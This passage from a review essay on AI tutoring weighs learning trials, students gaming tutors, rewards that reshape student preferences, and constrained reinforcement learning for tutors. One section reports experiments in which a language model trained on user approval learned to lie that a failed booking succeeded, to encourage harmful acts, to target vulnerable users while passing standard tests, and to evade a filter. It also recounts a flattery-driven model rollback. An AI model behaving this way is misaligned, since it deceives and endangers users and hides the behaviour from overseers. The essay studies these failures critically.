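A rough calculation supports the objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and the 15% usage rate applied to the sections of the same course, an average loss of 0.37 SD would mean that each user lost about 2.5 SD, enough to move a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class. Participation would have to fall by 6 SD per user, which is hardly possible.

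The assistant could have affected non-users indirectly, for example if instructors changed their teaching or assignments when they added it. Liu and colleagues also say that the results have to be interpreted in light of the wider use of AI at the university and in society. Chance could also explain the results, because with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers or demanding courses could shift the average considerably, even though the trial included more than 2,000 students.

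The trial is therefore weak evidence that talking to an AI tutor harms learning. It also doesn't show a short-run gain followed by a later loss, because the estimated effects on homework scores were zero or negative and researchers measured final grades at the end of the same term.

### Eight weeks in Sierra Leone

Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone found a large gain when teachers led the use of Gemini's Guided Learning feature. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes included the feature in about half of their mathematics lessons. Their students scored 0.258 SD higher than the others. *Teaching with Gemini*, the technical report by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports that the gain is statistically significant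 (p = 0.029). With that p-value, the true size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

Google had tuned Guided Learning to build understanding rather than give direct answers, but had not trained it on these students' test scores. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of its messages and direct solutions in 2%. Students sought solutions in 25% of their queries in the first week and 10% in the last.

Ghahramani equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that students normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. The same gain would equal about 0.9 to 1.3 years at the 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year that Chung and colleagues used for strong school systems. The score difference is better evidence than either estimate in years.

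How long the gain lasted is also unknown. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), which records the plans and progress of randomised trials, lists 8 December 2025 as the end of the program and 10 December as the end of data collection. The final test therefore took place no more than two days after the program ended. It covered some material taught weeks earlier, so it measured some retention, but it couldn't show what students would still know after a holiday.

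Students who were already stronger in mathematics gained the most, whereas in Taipei the beginners gained the most. The gap between stronger and weaker students would be even wider on a later test if the stronger students also forgot less, but narrower if the weaker students caught up. Two policies with the same average gain today could therefore differ later in which students they had helped.

### A mastery rule and a test one week later

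Oreopoulos and colleagues included a delayed test in their experiment. More than 6,000 students at 20 middle schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used a mathematics program called NUMI for one class period of about 50 minutes. About a week later, they answered four new questions in class. Two covered the topic they had practised, and two covered a topic that NUMI had given only to other students. Comparing the two topics helped separate the effect of practice from that of general mathematical ability.

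The researchers randomly gave half the students an AI tutor that offered hints and led them through their mistakes. The others saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. Half of each group also had to follow a mastery rule, which required three right answers in a row before they could move on. The AI tutor was designed to avoid giving direct answers, and nobody had trained it on delayed test results.

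Among students without the AI tutor, the mastery rule added 4.6 questions and 6.7 minutes to the first exercise and raised the share who reached three right answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, students under the rule did no better than those who had been free to move on.

Only 1.2 of the 4.6 extra answers were right. A student can also reach the threshold by luck, given enough tries. Someone who learns nothing and has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has a 12.5% chance of getting three right in a row after three questions, and about a 51% chance after ten. Oreopoulos and colleagues can't determine how many students reached the threshold this way and how many understood the method but forgot it within the week.

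This result shows a problem with one substitute for a delayed reward, which is to fit a model that predicts later test scores from what happens during a session and reward the tutor for the prediction. Students who understand more will probably produce more runs of right answers, so the runs may predict later scores quite well. But a policy could produce more runs by setting more questions, without improving what students remember. Similarly, Oreopoulos and Low found that mastered skills predicted progress on Khan Academy, but this does not establish whether pushing students over a mastery threshold would help them.

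By contrast, the AI tutor made students under the mastery rule 8.5 percentage points more likely to give a right answer immediately after a mistake. They also needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a right answer, but took 2.9 minutes longer to do so. A reward for questions completed per hour would penalize this tutor because its students worked more slowly.

A week later, 40.2% of these students correctly answered the question based on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had the mastery rule but no AI. If the tutor made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time. The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from the topic they had not practised. The gain is small, but among students with neither the AI tutor nor the mastery rule, practising a topic raised the score on the corresponding question by only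 4.3 percentage points.

It is less clear whether the benefit extended to harder material. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* says it appeared mainly on the easiest questions. Oreopoulos and colleagues are more cautious, because the AI tutor slowed students down and left them less time for the second, harder exercise. Students' weaker results on that exercise may reflect less practice rather than shallower understanding. In a separate check, the researchers report stronger effects on harder questions.

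### Few studies test later learning

Most research on conversational tutors does not include a delayed test. Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their survey by the strongest claim about learners that each supported.

| Strongest evidence | Studies | Studies with this evidence or stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of a component or single response | 12 | 88 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 | 76 |
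| Later behaviour or success on a task | 17 | 27 |
| Measured learning in real people | 9 | 10 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1 |

Adak and colleagues call this an evidence ladder. It ranks claims rather than the quality of the research, so a careful study of teaching quality may be better than a poorly run learning trial. Of the 34 studies that went beyond rating the tutor's replies and reported an outcome for a learner or a task, 10 measured learning in people and only one tested transfer or retention.

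The choice of test affects which tutor designs developers keep. EDUARDO's reward counted nothing after the dialogue ended, and the trained tutor stopped assigning independent work. A developer who also compares finished tutors only on an immediate test cannot detect any resulting loss in later learning.

Delayed tests are too slow to score thousands of training dialogues, but they can help choose among a few finished tutors. A simple trial would still need about 1,570 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two tutors at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups together would have about four times as many students as the main analysis in Taipei, and every student would have to take the delayed test.

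## Student autonomy and rewards that can change what students want

Student autonomy can mean being able to work alone, having a say in the teaching, or having aims that are still one's own. A delayed test without the tutor measures only the first. A tutoring policy can increase one kind of autonomy while reducing another. For example, a pupil who has to practise times tables has little choice at the time but will need less help later.

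Such a test measures independence, the ability to do the work without the tutor, so independence is the easiest of the three to reward. Choice means having a say over tasks and help, such as picking a topic or asking for a hint. Software can count a student's choices, but a simple count gives choosing between two similar exercises the same weight as dropping algebra. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, suggest asking who can start, veto or override each decision. They warn against inferring a student's authority from activity, since a student can look busy and self-directed while the software tightly restricts the options.

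Students form their own aims when they decide what to learn, and why, for reasons they can examine and revise. Tutoring logs do not record this. Developers could survey students about this, but a tutor that changes what students want also changes their answers, so a reward based on those answers would favour whichever aims were easiest to produce and satisfy.

### A button that reveals the best move

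The best evidence for limiting students' choice of help comes from a chess study. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025), in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, had 216 chess club members train at home for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that all had already trained for at least a year and that about half were 18 or younger.

The students played against a chess engine matched to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's page about the platform, explains that the software alerted every student when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. It then confirmed that the student had found the best move or explained the one they had missed. The researchers randomly assigned some students to a version whose only addition was a button that revealed the best move on demand.

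Students who could press a button to request moves from an AI improved by 30%, while students without the button improved by 64%, according to Poulidis's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, published by INSEAD Knowledge. The students with the button had done better during the training games, and their requests rose from about five moves per game in the first week to 11 by the last. Requesting help in positions that were hard but within the student's reach hurt learning, while help with trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the gap was still there weeks after the training ended.

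Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made the games less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, this drop would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. Less practice would then account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and the revealed moves would account for most of the rest.

Many students understood what was happening. One told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on". When the researchers asked which kind of training they would prefer in future, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips at all, the most common answer. A limit on help can therefore be what a student wants on reflection. A tutor could let students cap their hints before a session, when they aren't facing a difficult position and tempted to ask for help.

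In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model junior researchers and show that access to AI can make them worse off even if they never use it, because resisting temptation takes effort. This is an exception to economists' usual assumption that an extra option can't harm a person, who can ignore it. The model also allows for cases in which AI leads people to acquire more skill.

The chess experiment tested only one kind of choice, access to a full solution at any moment. Students might have learned more from a button that gave a partial hint, or from choosing what to practise. The designers wrote the rules for the alerts, so the result doesn't show that a trained policy would time its help well. Both groups improved more than club members who took no part, but people who join a paid training program may be more motivated than those who don't.

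Studies in other settings mostly agree that help on demand can replace practice. Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey (2026) found in randomised trials with 1,222 people that AI assistance reduced persistence and made people perform worse without it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of a course on mathematical proof, students with earlier access to AI got higher homework marks but did no better on an exam taken without AI. Once everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam. Less confident students also sent more messages, so difficulty with the course may explain part of that link.

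People may also ask for feedback at the wrong moments. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* used data on 52,000 online chess players, who were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later play, but feedback on successes made it worse.

### What students gain from choosing

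The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need alongside competence and good relationships. In this theory, students act autonomously when they accept the reasons for what they do, even if someone else set the task. A teacher who explains why a class has to practise fractions can therefore support autonomy without offering an alternative task.

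*Pathways to Student Motivation* (Bureau, Howard and colleagues, 2021) combined 144 studies of more than 79,000 students and found that those whose teachers supported their autonomy were more likely to work because they were interested or because they valued the subject. *Need Support and Need Thwarting* reviews research linking this kind of motivation to persistence and better grades. Much of this evidence is correlational, and students' motivation may also lead teachers to be more supportive.

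Experiments on choice itself have had more mixed results. *The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* (2008) pooled 41 studies and found that having a choice increased motivation, effort and performance. But a meta-analysis of 18 studies of educational technology by Karich, Burns and Maki found that giving students control over things such as pace and sequence had an average effect close to zero (0.05 SD). Education Week (2014) quotes their conclusion that the effects are "neither powerful nor consistent". Borchers and colleagues describe a Python course in which more choice and better information was associated with higher engagement and motivation but not with more learning, which its designers attributed to the burden of extra decisions.

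In the 2008 meta-analysis, choices unrelated to the teaching raised motivation most, which helps to reconcile these results. Picking the characters in a word problem may make a child keener without requiring the child to know which problem would teach the most. Beginners lack that knowledge, which they would need to choose the problem itself. Atkinson's vocabulary students had some of it, since their own order of words worked better than a random one but worse than the trained policy's.

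*AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) distinguishes the control students have from the control they feel they have. A policy rewarded for students' sense of control could learn to exploit that reward by offering trivial choices, such as a new background colour every five minutes, while deciding everything else itself. Children may be especially easy to satisfy this way. In two experiments with participants aged 8 to 25, *Sensitivity to the Instrumental Value of Choice Increases Across Development* found that people overvalued making their own choices, and that older participants took more account of whether choosing paid off. BOLD, a publication on children's learning, recommends adjusting how much control a child has as the child progresses and checking whether each change helps.

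### Students who game the tutor

A student who has no say over the exercises can still refuse to do them properly. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who used a mathematics tutor for two lessons on scatterplots. Observers recorded what one pupil was doing for 20 seconds, then moved to the next, making 563 observations. They counted both clicking through hints and rapid guessing as gaming the system. A pupil might guess, for example, by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the tutor accepted an answer.

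Pupils spent only 3% of their time gaming, and 24% of them did it at least once. They spent 11% of their time chatting, but gaming was the better predictor of lower scores on the final test (a correlation of −0.38). The eight pupils who gamed most averaged 44% on that test, compared with 68% for the 24 pupils who had known just as little at the start but never gamed. With so few pupils, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

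The pupils who gamed most were no more likely than others to chat or stare into space, so boredom with the subject probably doesn't explain their gaming. Baker and colleagues suggest that these pupils cared more about finishing than learning, or had given up on steps they expected to fail. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* reports that later research linked gaming to frustration, lower state test scores and lower college enrolment.

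Estimates of how many students game a tutor vary widely. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* gives a range of 10–40% across several systems, while *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a study that put it at 94%. Definitions probably explain much of the difference, since a single lapse that a classroom observer would miss can show up in a log of a whole course.

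Removing the features that students exploit can start what Baker and colleagues call an arms race, and it can harm the majority who use hints well. Students can also easily work around a chatbot's restrictions. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) observes that they can rephrase a request or demand the answer more directly, without the embarrassment they might feel in front of a teacher. They can also switch to another chatbot. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a small interview study of computer science students, all six who discussed quizzes opposed restrictions on answers, and two said they would switch models if theirs refused. The kind of help students wanted depended on how much time they had. Four admitted to copying answers when a deadline was close, but most preferred to understand the solution when they had enough time.

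When a pupil games the tutor by clicking through every hint, the exercises may be too hard. A policy that learns only to block the clicks removes this evidence without solving the problem.

### Teaching better or making the student easier to please

A developer could try to respect students' wishes by rewarding a tutor for satisfying them. The tutor can increase that reward by teaching better, but also by changing students so that they are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the standard model of sequential decisions to cover this possibility. They replaced its single fixed reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the situation and θ, so the person may judge the same action differently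 a week later.

Suppose a tutor gives a student two lessons, and in each it can either explain why a method works or supply a recipe to copy. The student starts out wanting to understand. An explanation doesn't change that, but after one recipe the student wants only quick answers. These invented ratings, out of 10, show how satisfied the student would be with each kind of lesson.

| Lesson | Student who wants to understand | Student who wants quick answers |
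|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 6 | 3 |
| Recipe | 4 | 9 |

The ranking of two explanations against two recipes depends on which wishes the developer uses to judge them.

| Wishes used to judge both lessons | Two explanations | Two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| The student's wishes at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| The wishes a recipe produces | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| The student's wishes during each lesson | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

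A policy rewarded for satisfaction after each lesson is scored by the last row, so it learns to give recipes. The student truthfully reports being satisfied with the second lesson. But if the student's wishes had stayed the same, two recipes would have earned only 8 points, so 5 of the 13 points come from changing what the student wants.

Looking further ahead makes this worse. A policy that counts only the next lesson would choose explanations, which earn 6, over recipes, which earn 4. Over ten lessons, however, recipes would earn 85 and explanations 60. A longer horizon helped with forgetting, but here it gives the policy time to earn more reward from a changed preference. Short horizons can also fail. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's immediate interest but damages trust later. They conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive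 to influence people.

We can't tell from the numbers whether the change is bad. If we swap the words "explanation" and "recipe" throughout the example, the student starts out wanting quick answers, sits through one demanding lesson, and comes to enjoy understanding. The sums are the same, but most teachers would call this a success. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that an objectionable influence in their own examples can look desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story.

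### A pupil who wants to stop

Developers therefore need a standard for deciding whose wishes count. For example, a 13-year-old might tell the tutor that maths is boring and that they want to give up practice and spend the time on music.

If the tutor follows the pupil's present wishes, it stops. This takes the pupil seriously, and the tutor can observe the wish at once. But the pupil may want to stop tonight and still want to pass in June, just as the chess players wanted to improve and pressed the button anyway. Treating today's wish as permanent creates another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. A tutor built to serve today's wish would still be discouraging maths two years later, when the pupil had decided to become a sound engineer and needed maths.

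If a tutor were judged by later endorsement, the adult whom the pupil becomes would decide whether it was right. Many adults are glad that someone made them continue. But the tutor helps to determine who that adult is. The same pupil may become an engineer who is grateful for the pressure to continue or a musician who is grateful for the freedom to stop, so either decision could be endorsed later. A policy rewarded for endorsement would also get more reward by persuading people that it had served them well. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by a person's final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence them.

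The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a standard that depends less on predicting whether anyone will be grateful. In a 1980 essay, he argued that children have a right to an open future. Children can't use some rights until they are adults, so other people have to hold those rights in trust for them and can violate them in advance by closing off options. Many courses and jobs require school mathematics, which is a good reason not to let a 13-year-old drop it for good, but a much weaker reason to insist on another twenty minutes tonight. No one can keep every future open, because time spent on algebra can't be spent on the piano, and some musical careers depend on an early start. A tutor rewarded for the number of options it preserved might push every pupil to study a little of everything.

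A parent or teacher can find out things the tutor can't, such as that the pupil is exhausted or that the exercises are two years too easy, and is accountable for the decision. But their judgment also reflects their own interests, such as a parent's ambition or a teacher's need to keep the class together. Using their judgment as the standard therefore privileges one set of preferences, in Carroll and colleagues' terms, and someone has to justify that choice. If the adult's approval became the reward, the tutor could also learn to influence the adult, perhaps with flattering progress reports.

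Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be very useful. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only if the person would rate the result at least as good as having no system, under every set of preferences they could come to have. A pupil who wants to stop would rather do no more practice, so a maths tutor following this rule would do nothing.

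The standards are more useful when applied to each decision separately. A pupil who stops for the evening loses little and can resume tomorrow, so the present wish should usually prevail. Giving up the subject is hard to reverse, so an open future and an informed adult's judgment matter most there. In neither case does the tutor have a reason to keep trying to change what the pupil wants until the pupil drops the request.

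### Influence and manipulation

Schools try to make children care about evidence or enjoy novels, so changing what a student wants can't be wrong in itself. Carroll and colleagues name educational assistants as a case where influence may be the main benefit. Teaching differs from manipulation because it gives students reasons, skills and experiences they can use to judge the new aim, while manipulation gets around that judgment, for instance by hiding relevant facts or exploiting fear, loneliness or fatigue.

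One practical test of a tutor's influence is whether it would still work after being explained honestly to the pupil. A pupil who is shown a problem they couldn't solve in March and can solve now may become keener on maths, and learning why the tutor chose that problem would not spoil the effect. A message that the tutor will be sad if the pupil leaves could keep the pupil practising just as long, but it would stop working once the pupil knew that the software wouldn't be sad and that training had selected the message because it kept people from leaving. Young children can't always follow such an explanation, so a parent or teacher should be able to apply the test for them.

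Definitions of manipulation often require an intention, which makes them hard to apply to a trained policy. A developer, or a court applying a legal ban, can instead examine what the training rewarded. In the recipe example, recalculating the reward using the student's original wishes showed that 5 points came from changing those wishes. This calculation would also flag the inspiring lesson, so someone still has to look at how the tutor caused the change.

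### Models trained on users' approval

Experiments outside tutoring show how readily training on approval can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started from a language model that already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

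In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

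Like the user with the failed booking, a student can't directly see whether the help worked. A tutor that says "You've got it now" may earn a thumbs-up whether or not it is true.

When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. If a tutor did the same with 2% of its students, a reviewer who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen students would have a 13% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed little or no difference between the trained model and the original.

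Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which worked only partly. They mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped and stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

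The users in these experiments were language models instructed to reward bad replies in certain situations. The results therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found a milder form of the problem with real people. Training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

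A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that a developer can test a model extensively and still release one that tries too hard to please users, and that user ratings may not reveal the problem.

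## Limits built into the policy

Every reward described so far had a gap that a training algorithm could exploit. A developer can accept these gaps and limit what the policy may do. Some limits hold however much reward a forbidden move would earn, while others can be outweighed by a large enough reward.

### Penalties, bans and averages

Suppose a tutor has two moves. A shortcut that keeps the student busy but teaches nothing earns 1, and real teaching earns 0.6.

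Subtracting a penalty from the reward for the shortcut works if the penalty is above 0.4. If a redesign of the app makes the shortcut more engaging and raises its reward to 3, the penalty has to be above 2.4. Any fixed penalty will therefore fail if the reward for the shortcut rises enough.

A ban removes the shortcut from the policy's available moves, so its probability is zero however much reward it would earn. Someone has to recognise the shortcut in advance, though. This is feasible for a policy with eight moves, but nobody can list every sentence that gives an answer away. EDUARDO's gates are closer to a steep penalty than to a ban, because the tutor still earns reward whenever it gives away an answer and the judge misses it.

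A limit on an average lets the policy use the shortcut in a limited share of steps, such as a quarter. The policy then gets its highest average reward, 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, by using the shortcut in the full quarter. Raising the reward for the shortcut to 3 doesn't increase that share. But if the limit applies to the average over all students, the policy could use the shortcut at every step with a quarter of them and never with the rest.

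Developers often enforce limits on such averages with a multiplier, a penalty that the training algorithm adjusts. The multiplier rises while the average is over the limit and falls when the average is under it, but never below zero. If the shortcut earned 3, the algorithm would raise the multiplier towards 2.4. But the adjustment stops when training ends, so the multiplier can't respond if later students behave differently.

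### SmartTutor's four limits

Olukola and Rahimi set four limits for SmartTutor, the tutor in their simulated Python classroom. The software enforced two of them while the policy was learning, but the researchers only measured the other two afterwards, from the session logs.

| Limit | Rule | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | A concept is available only if estimated mastery of each prerequisite is at least 0.5 | Enforced |
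| Progress | Over ten steps, mastery of the concepts the student is ready for but hasn't mastered rises by at least 0.0023 on average | Measured only |
| Cognitive demand | The tutor's moves average at least 0.4 over ten steps, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Enforced |
| Engagement tied to mastery | After the first ten steps, total engagement reward is at most 1.2 times total mastery reward, with both on a common scale | Measured only |

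The demand scale rates moves by how much thinking they require. Encouragement scores 0, a simple explanation 0.2, a hint 0.3 and a detailed explanation 0.4. Examples and knowledge checks score 0.5, exercises 0.8 and challenges 1. A tutor could satisfy the limit with ten detailed explanations in a row, or with six encouragements and four challenges.

The progress threshold was harder to choose. The researchers first tried 0.02, but every policy failed in every ten-step window. They lowered it to a level met in three-quarters of windows by a policy rewarded only for mastery. The threshold therefore reflects what one simulated policy achieved rather than how fast a student should learn.

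### The severity index

To compare policies, Olukola and Rahimi multiply the share of the maximum reward that a policy earns by its violation rate. The maximum is the highest total that any of the policies earned. The violation rate combines progress, demand and engagement by squaring the three rates, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For the tutor with limits, this gives

√((0.214² + 0.058² + 0.345²) ÷ 3) = 0.237.

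Prerequisites don't count towards the index.

| Policy | Too little progress | Too little demand | Engagement outruns mastery | Violation rate | Share of maximum reward | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | 53.8% | 70.8% | 67.7% | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Mixed reward | 51.7% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 0.606 | 0.524 | 0.317 |
| Mastery reward | 25.0% | 39.1% | 32.9% | 0.328 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
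| Mixed reward with limits | 21.4% | 5.8% | 34.5% | 0.237 | 0.433 | 0.102 |

The index is 0.645 (1.000 × 0.645) for the engagement reward and about 0.317 (0.524 × 0.606) for the mixed reward. Adding the limits reduces the mixed-reward index to about 0.10 (0.433 × 0.237). The limits also cut encouragement from 32.6% of steps to 12.2%.

The best evidence for the limits comes from the two rules the software did not enforce. Violations of the progress rule fell from 51.7% to 21.4%, and violations of the engagement rule fell from 70.4% to 34.5%. The low violation rate for cognitive demand is weaker evidence, because the software was meant to enforce that minimum.

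### Comparison with a plain mastery reward

A policy rewarded only for mastery, with no limits, has an index of 0.105, almost the same as the tutor with limits. When Olukola and Rahimi compared individual sessions, the average gap was 0.021 in favour of the limits, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The simulated students also learned about the same amount with either tutor. For example, average learners gained 0.018 in mastery per concept with the mastery-only policy and 0.017 with the limits.

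The two tutors taught differently, though. The one rewarded for mastery spent about two-thirds of its steps on explanations, while the one with limits assigned roughly twice as many exercises and challenges. That difference could matter a great deal to a real student, but the simulation can't show which tutor is better because the researchers decided in advance how much each kind of move teaches.

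The comparison also favours the tutor with limits because one of the three violation rates concerns a rule it was forced to follow. Recalculating the index from progress and engagement alone gives 0.124 for the tutor with limits and 0.093 for the mastery reward, which reverses their order. The mixed reward without limits still does much worse, at 0.324. Adding limits therefore undid much of the harm from rewarding engagement, but so did removing engagement from the reward.

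A further problem is that each policy's total reward seems to be counted in the units of its own reward. The mastery policy's reported total of 47.5 is almost exactly its average gain summed over the 27 concepts and multiplied by 100, the scaling factor for mastery. Raising that factor to 200 would not change the best way to earn the reward, but it would double the policy's index to 0.21. The index can also be low because a tutor earns little reward, even if it breaks the rules often. A tutor that broke all three rules all the time but earned a tenth of the maximum reward would score 0.10.

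Olukola and Rahimi rescored the same sessions with 20 combinations of window length and demand floor to test how much the ranking depends on those choices. The engagement policy ranked last and the mixed policy second to last every time. The tutor with limits beat the mastery reward in 11 of the 12 combinations with a floor of 0.40 or lower, but lost to it in all eight with a higher floor.

In another check, they lowered every demand score between 0 and 1 by a fifth. The tutor with limits then fell short of the floor in 74% of windows, up from 6%. Its moves had averaged 0.433, just above the required 0.4, as expected of a policy that gains nothing by going further. The check shows that the 5.8% in the table depends heavily on the scores the designers assigned to each move. It doesn't show that such limits are useless, because a tutor trained under stricter scoring would have behaved differently.

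### Removing one limit at a time

To see which limit mattered more, the researchers switched off each enforced rule in turn. Without the demand floor, the index rose from 0.102 to 0.264, and the policy sometimes did little but repeat one move. One session of 150 steps contained 137 simple explanations, a second contained 140 examples, and a third contained 133 encouragements. The training algorithm had apparently converged on whichever move brought high rewards early on.

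Without the prerequisite check, the index rose to 0.240. Olukola and Rahimi conclude, mainly from the repetitive sessions, that the demand floor matters most, but the two increases are not significantly different (p = 0.285).

After the researchers switched off the prerequisite check, violations of the demand floor rose from 5.8% to 60.4%, even though the floor was supposed to remain in force. They suggest that the check had encouraged variety by steering the tutor towards suitable concepts. But if the software enforces the floor, it should hold however little the tutor varies its moves. Either the enforcement was weaker than described, or switching off the check also weakened the floor. Either way, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two rules.

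It also can't show whether the prerequisite check stops a policy from picking concepts too early. The researchers assumed that the policies without the check did not do this, and they did not count violations.

### MC-CPO

If a tutoring policy's actions are filtered only after training, the policy may never have learned what to do when the filter blocks its top-ranked action. Olukola and Rahimi (2026) therefore made the limits part of the training problem in *MC-CPO* (mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimization).

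MC-CPO rewards the policy only for engagement. Mastery determines which actions are available. The policy can choose a concept only once the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite has reached a threshold, so its options grow as the student learns. Three multipliers penalise the policy for too little progress, too little cognitive demand, and engagement without learning. Each multiplier rises while the average level of the problem it penalises exceeds a set limit.

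The simplest test used the same rewards as the example above, 1 for a shortcut and 0.6 for teaching. The policy without limits took the shortcut 99.9% of the time. MC-CPO almost never did, and its reward was 0.600. A third policy was trained without limits, and the shortcut was blocked afterwards. Its reward was close to zero because by then it had almost stopped choosing to teach.

The paper presents this as proof that filtering after training can be worse than training within the limits. That is true of a filter that only deletes moves, but a filter that replaced the shortcut with teaching would earn the full 0.6, and the theorem's conditions allow such a filter. A fixed penalty above 0.4 would also have solved this problem, but the results tables for the test omit penalties.

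A harder test had five steps for teaching five concepts, each a prerequisite for the next, and the shortcut was always available.

| Policy | Use of the shortcut | Reward | Concepts learned (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 93% | 4.77 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut blocked after training | 0% | 2.94 | 1.3 |
| MC-CPO | 30% | 3.54 | 2.3 |

The last column is calculated from the reported costs, which count the steps that taught nothing. MC-CPO taught the most, since the filtered policy often returned to concepts the student already knew. MC-CPO's reward was also higher, but this doesn't count in its favour, because five steps without the shortcut can earn at most 2.94 and everything above that came from the shortcut. The constraint limited only an average, so the policy could still take the shortcut some of the time, and it did.

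The budgets determine how strict the limits are. Olukola and Rahimi set each budget as a fraction of the unlimited policy's cost, and allowed a further 10%. In a simulated course with 15 concepts, MC-CPO cut the cost for low demand by about half, for engagement without learning by 15%, and for lack of progress by 5%. All three counted as within budget. They accept that a school would need budgets based on teaching standards, such as measurable progress in a given share of lessons.

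In the same course, adding a fixed penalty changed none of the reported results. The paper concludes that penalties are too weak for this purpose, but at the weight it gives, the penalty for engagement without learning would have removed about 27 points from a total reward of about 35. Perhaps few steps raised mastery, so the penalty applied to nearly every move and gave the policy no reason to prefer one over another. A penalty aimed at particular moves might have worked.

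### Results from student records

Olukola and Rahimi also used records from two real platforms. The Junyi Academy data, from a Taiwanese learning site, has 16.2 million interactions from 72,758 students. XES3G5M, a Chinese mathematics dataset, has 5.1 million interactions from 14,453 students. Compared with the other methods, MC-CPO raised the average mastery gain per session by 18.3% on the Junyi data and 54.0% on XES3G5M. It lowered the severity index by 18.4% and 39.8%, respectively.

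The researchers turned these students' records into simulated practice episodes, with a map of prerequisites and estimates of mastery, and ran MC-CPO in those rather than with the students. The gains are therefore in estimated mastery. None of the training runs on the Junyi data met all the budgets, and only 20% of those on XES3G5M did. The baseline figures for XES3G5M are also the same as those from the simulated 15-concept course. This may be an error, and it makes the larger of the two gains hard to trust.

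The records contain many interactions in which a student did something but estimated mastery did not rise, 26.5% on Junyi and 3.1% on XES3G5M. The paper treats these as evidence that engagement does not always lead to learning on real platforms. That may be true, but such interactions can also be a normal part of learning. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, a single wrong answer lowered the estimate from 0.40 to 0.22, although the student might have learned from the mistake. The large difference between the platforms may also be partly due to how the researchers estimated mastery.

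A simulation built from records can show whether a training algorithm finds shortcuts and whether limits stop it, but it is much less reliable for sequences of exercises that no student has followed. If everyone in the records studied fractions before ratios, the simulated response to the opposite order comes from the model's assumptions. Such assumptions can hurt some students more than others. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* reports that its trained policy did worse when the simulated learners were altered, particularly with weaker learners. A more detailed description of the student's state made the policy more robust.

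### When the mastery estimate is wrong

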